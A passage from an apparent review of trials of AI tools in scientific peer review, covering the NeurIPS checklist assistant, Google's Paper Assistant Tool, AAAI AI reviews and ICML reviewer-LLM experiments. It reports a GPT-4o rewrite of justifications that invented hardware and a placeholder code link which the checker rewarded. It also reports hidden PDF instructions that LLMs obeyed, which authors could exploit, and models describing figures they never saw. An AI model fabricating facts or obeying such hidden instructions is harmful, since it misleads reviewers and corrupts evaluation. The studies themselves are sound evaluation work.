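The main problem is that there was no control group. Authors used the assistant in the last days before a deadline, when most people are revising their papers anyway, so there is no way to tell which changes it caused. NeurIPS had warned that places might be limited and would go to whoever registered first. If the team had instead drawn lots among the 539 registrations, they could have compared the final papers of authors with and without access. Goldberg and colleagues themselves recommend randomized experiments as the next step.

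The participants were also volunteers, and about 90% of those who later answered the second survey had expected the assistant to be useful. Authors who distrusted LLMs, or did not want to send one their unpublished work, probably stayed away. Goldberg and colleagues found no substantial difference in initial expectations between people who answered the second survey and people who skipped it, but those who had a bad experience may still have been less willing to fill in another form. The 63 respondents correspond to only about a third of the 184 papers.

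No expert checked how many of the comments were correct. The closest thing to such a check is Liu and Shah's earlier test, in which GPT-4 was right about checklist items only as often as the papers' authors were.

A bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), gives some idea of what an expert check might have found. Wielinga had Gemini 3.0 Flash, a newer Google model, fill in the checklist for about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers and compared its answers with those of human annotators. The model matched them roughly 94% of the time or more on claims and limitations, but only about 65% of the time on broader impacts and 47% on licences. The annotators agreed closely with one another about licences, so the question was not simply ambiguous. The model tended to miss information that was scattered through a paper or available only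 outside the PDF. The 2024 assistant was also restricted to a single document and may well have made similar mistakes.

The evidence indicates that many of the authors who tried the assistant and answered the survey found something in its comments worth acting on. The full paper says that the changes authors made cannot be causally attributed to the assistant, so the Peer Review Congress abstract goes too far in concluding that the assistant "was shown to aid a small group of authors to ensure scientific rigor".

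### A trial with a control group

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related randomized experiment on 31,020 papers that researchers had posted on the preprint site arXiv in the first half of 2024. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the authors received an email with a link to LLM-generated feedback. The other authors received nothing. Over the next month, the first group posted 12.55% more revised versions than the second.

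The increase was small in absolute terms because few authors in either group revised their papers. It amounted to 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors may never have opened the link, and the feedback arrived one to five months after they had posted the paper, so a tool that authors request before a deadline could have a much larger effect. Still, the comparison shows that 39 revised checklists out of 40 are weak evidence of the assistant's effect when we don't know what authors would have done without it.

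Wang and colleagues can say that their email caused the extra revisions, but not that the revisions improved the papers. They also can't fully separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of receiving any message about one's paper. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra changes were more often to a paper's substance than to its wording, which is some evidence that authors had read the comments.

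### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Authors have since received private AI feedback before a deadline from a much more ambitious tool, Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which looks for errors in the research itself, such as a broken proof or a badly designed experiment. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. One AI agent divides the paper into segments and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Other agents then examine each segment in depth, with the whole paper available as context. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to check for invented papers or theorems.

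Authors first used PAT in November 2025, before the deadline for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. ICML followed in January 2026 and NeurIPS in the spring. Uptake was far higher than for the checklist assistant. More than 80% of papers submitted to STOC by the end of the trial had opted in, according to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. At ICML, PAT gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, at a conference with 24,371 submissions. Jayaram and colleagues report these survey results:

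| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found substantive gaps in theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Led authors to run new experiments | not given | 31% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 responses at ICML, with 73.3% rather than 90.7% finding the feedback very or mostly helpful. They also specify that the 35.4% refers only to authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only to those whose papers had experimental results.

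The last two rows are more informative than anything in the checklist survey. Authors counted a gap in theory only if it took them more than an hour to fix, and they can judge well whether a proof in their own paper was wrong. Feedback of this kind clearly improved some papers. One STOC author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight pages of new and changed material to fix.

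PAT's developers have also tested it on errors whose location was already known, which the checklist team did not do for the comments that authors received. The test used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 confirmed errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors with a single request and 89.7% when it ran inside PAT. These were scientists' real mistakes, which avoids the main weakness of planted errors. But the STOC and ICML authors had used a version of PAT built on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the 89.7% does not describe the feedback they received. The test also did not measure how often PAT flagged something correct as an error.

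False alarms seem to be common. About 44% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents did not consider the feedback even mostly grounded in fact, though nearly all of them wanted to use PAT again. Authors can evidently benefit a lot from unreliable feedback because they know their own work well enough to discard the bad comments. High satisfaction with PAT or the checklist assistant is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

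Later versions should be more accurate. For NeurIPS 2026, Google improved PAT's ability to check facts and compare a paper with related work, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. Little evidence on that trial has been published. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, reports only that 54.4% of respondents "reported an improvement in performance", without saying whether the tool or the respondents' papers performed better.

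Self-selection into the trial is much less of a concern for PAT at STOC, where most authors opted in, than it was in the checklist study. The surveys are still voluntary, however, and the 869 responses at ICML amount to about 19% of the papers. PAT also shares the checklist study's most important limit, because none of the three conferences has reported a comparison with a randomly chosen group of papers that went without it. ICML loosened its eligibility rules during the trial until almost any author could use the tool. That was fairer to authors, but it gave up a chance to find out whether reviewers thought the papers that used PAT were better.

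Jayaram and colleagues raise the possibility that AI feedback will make reviewers' work harder. If it removes the obvious faults from weak papers, those papers will look stronger than they are, and reviewers will have to spend more effort telling them apart from the good ones.

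## From helping authors to judging papers: manipulation and later trials

Only authors saw the checklist assistant's comments and labels, so an author would gain nothing by getting a green label with a false justification. If reviewers or editors relied on the labels, authors would benefit from green ones and might find easier ways to get them than improving the paper.

### Fooling the checklist assistant

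Goldberg and colleagues tested how easily authors could do this. They had a second LLM, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in all 234 submissions in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The team scored the rewritten justifications several times, so one lucky run doesn't explain the increase.

Some of the increase may have been deserved, since a justification can be true but badly written. But the team read the new justifications and found that the LLM had also made things up. It had described computer hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original justification, and had given a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant gave these inventions full marks. It could not check the address because it could not open links. Missing the invented hardware is more worrying, because the assistant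 had the paper and instructions to look for discrepancies with it. Goldberg and colleagues do not report how often the LLM invented facts, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from false statements rather than better wording.

One possible fix is to ignore the justifications. In *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simeonova (2026) used the same model as Wielinga to fill in the checklist for 80 papers without showing it the authors' answers. The model agreed with human annotators 85% of the time on average. It again did worst on licences (40%), where it usually required an explicit licence and the annotators accepted a citation. Authors could still put false information in the paper itself, but reviewers and readers would see it. Simeonova did not test manipulation, and the sample contained only accepted papers,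 so the thesis doesn't show how well the method would catch a bad submission.

Goldberg and colleagues also warn that the assistant can miss real problems, such as an error in a proof, and that authors who rely on it too much may overlook problems that need human judgement. These risks, like the team's concerns about confidentiality and bias against unconventional research, probably become more serious when a conference uses the tool to judge papers. For example, an author who doesn't want to send a paper to an outside company can decline to use a voluntary assistant, but has no such choice if the conference sends every submission.

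The team concluded that LLMs cannot fully replace human expertise in this work, and that relying on them without human oversight would let skilled authors exploit them. They suggested that LLMs could still help journals and conferences check that papers follow their guidelines.

### The organisers' position in 2025

Guyon, Khuong, Rachmat, Ullah and Xu took a similar position at the NeurIPS event they organised in December 2025. In their slides, Khuong and colleagues give the goal as "not to replace human experts but augment their capabilities". AI would take over data-heavy tasks and leave people more time for a paper's content. They also call for models that resist attacks and ground their answers in reliable sources, and for benchmarks that measure fairness and depth of analysis. The uses they list for editors include checking whether papers follow guidelines, to help reject papers before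 review. This is close to the use that the manipulation test raised concerns about, so the proposal depends heavily on models becoming harder to fool.

Among the invited speakers, Shah repeated the case for testing whether AI reviewers find errors, and warned that people can manipulate the software that matches papers with reviewers. In one study, an AI-assisted attack had a 58% chance of moving a reviewer from 1,001st place to the top three for a chosen paper. Yutaro Yamada of the company Sakana AI had a more ambitious goal. The programme by Khuong and colleagues describes his work towards a conference where AI systems both write and review the research. The third speaker, Nitya Thakkar, presented a trial that fits the organisers' position well, because the AI only advised reviewers.

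### Advice for reviewers and extra reviews for editors

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial, which took place at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an LLM-based tool compared it with the paper and privately suggested improvements, mostly ways to make vague comments more specific. The tool did not add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

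The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the tool skipped some selected reviews, mostly ones that were already well written. But even if reviewers revised none of the skipped reviews, they would still have revised 22.4% of all those selected, more than twice the control rate.

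Whether the reviews improved is less clear. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews also tended to be longer, which may have made them look better, as padding did in Shah's experiment. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial shows that reviewers will act on private AI advice, but not that they caught more errors or that the conference chose better papers.

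AAAI, another large AI conference, went further by giving AI criticism directly to the people who decided on papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews had no scores or recommendations. The system examined each paper in several stages, running code and searching the web if needed, then criticised and revised its draft review. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

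In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated AI and human reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six, with their biggest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Respondents thought they did worse on the other three, overemphasising minor issues, making more technical errors and giving more unhelpful suggestions.

These are still opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. This may be partly because the AI reviews never recommended rejection, and authors tend to rate reviews higher when they recommend acceptance. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was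 that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Some respondents also feared that authors would start writing papers to please the AI, much as GPT-4o had rewritten the checklist justifications. Because every paper received an AI review, the study had no control group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

### When reviewers use LLMs themselves

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that did have a control group. It compared two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned LLMs. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one.

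| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but controlling for review length halved this difference.

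The team also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers willing to follow either, then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The permissive group again wrote slightly longer reviews, but rated quality did not differ significantly. Scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. This is good evidence that choosing between these two policies has little effect on scores.

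It is much weaker evidence about the effect of LLMs, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. A program that detects AI-written text classified only 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4% for the permissive group. Such programs make mistakes, but the two groups clearly differed less in practice than their policies did. The permissive policy also banned letting an LLM judge the paper, which is the use that matters most here.

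To catch rule-breakers, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs that told any LLM reading them to include two particular phrases in its output. Both phrases turned up in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. Reviewers admitted to a far higher rate of LLM use in the survey, so this method probably missed most LLM use. The result also shows that LLMs in 2026 still sometimes obeyed instructions hidden in a paper, as GPT-4 had done in Liu and Shah's test three years earlier. A dishonest author could use the same weakness to ask for a good review. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, also reports that manipulation remains a problem.

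The NeurIPS 2026 experiment should show more clearly how reviewers use an LLM. According to NeurIPS, the experiment randomly assigns participating reviewers one of three conditions for each paper: no AI assistance, open-ended use of an LLM built into OpenReview, or the same LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The system logs every exchange, so the researchers won't have to rely on reviewers' own accounts, but it can't stop someone from using another LLM privately. Reviewers and authors must both consent, so the results may not apply to people who object to AI. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Deisenroth and colleagues explain that NeurIPS kept Google's Paper Assistant Tool out of the experiment and that the tool, like the checklist assistant, was separate from the review process.

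ICLR requires reviewers to submit an initial report written without AI. If their final review differs substantially from it, the conference may reject all of their own papers.

### How good are AI criticisms?

Unlike the trials above, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had experts check whether each AI criticism was correct. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from human reviewers and three AI models, which could also read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

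| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. This partly reflects the study's rules, which limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and made nearly nine on average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the AI, but it also led the models to leave out minor points, which lower a reviewer's percentage. The best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did (544 against 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists assessed it).

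The AI reviewers were particularly useful for checking statistics and code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read a paper's code, which the scientist rarely had time to do. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of these were correct. The most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 asked for the release of analysis details that physicists at CERN normally keep within their collaboration. AI reviewers also complained that information was missing when it was in the paper, as the checklist assistant had done in 2024. They also repeated one another, so three AI reviewers would give an editor less variety than three people. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, both criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans.

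Alharbi (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, review them. Most of the errors were contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the one in the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper. When the models received only the text, about half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

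The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim, Yoon and colleagues mainly measured how many of a reviewer's criticisms were good, while Alharbi measured how many known errors a reviewer found. A reviewer can make excellent criticisms and still miss a wrong number in the abstract. Alharbi's models were also much older and had no tools, so 12.1% is a poor guide to what the best systems could do in 2026. When Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 planted errors, it caught 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a single-prompt review. Google's Paper Assistant Tool did better still on real errors. Human reviewers also miss errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment by Shah in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a serious error planted in a paper.

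Alharbi's results on scores are more relevant to gatekeeping. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. Working from text alone, the two models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so their scores would have been almost useless for choosing papers. The study of *Nature*-family papers cannot show whether newer models do better, because all 82 papers were eventually published and the study compared individual criticisms, not scores. Encouragingly, Alharbi found that attaching prestigious or obscure universities to a paper changed neither its scores nor the number of errors found. However, this result doesn't show whether the models are biased against unconventional research, which was the checklist team's worry.

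The case for AI criticism has since grown stronger. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They also cite two journal studies that disagree with each other. In one, human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts King and Worthington's result as a limited demonstration that AI can do reviewers' work of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and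 human reviewers whom the editor trusts.
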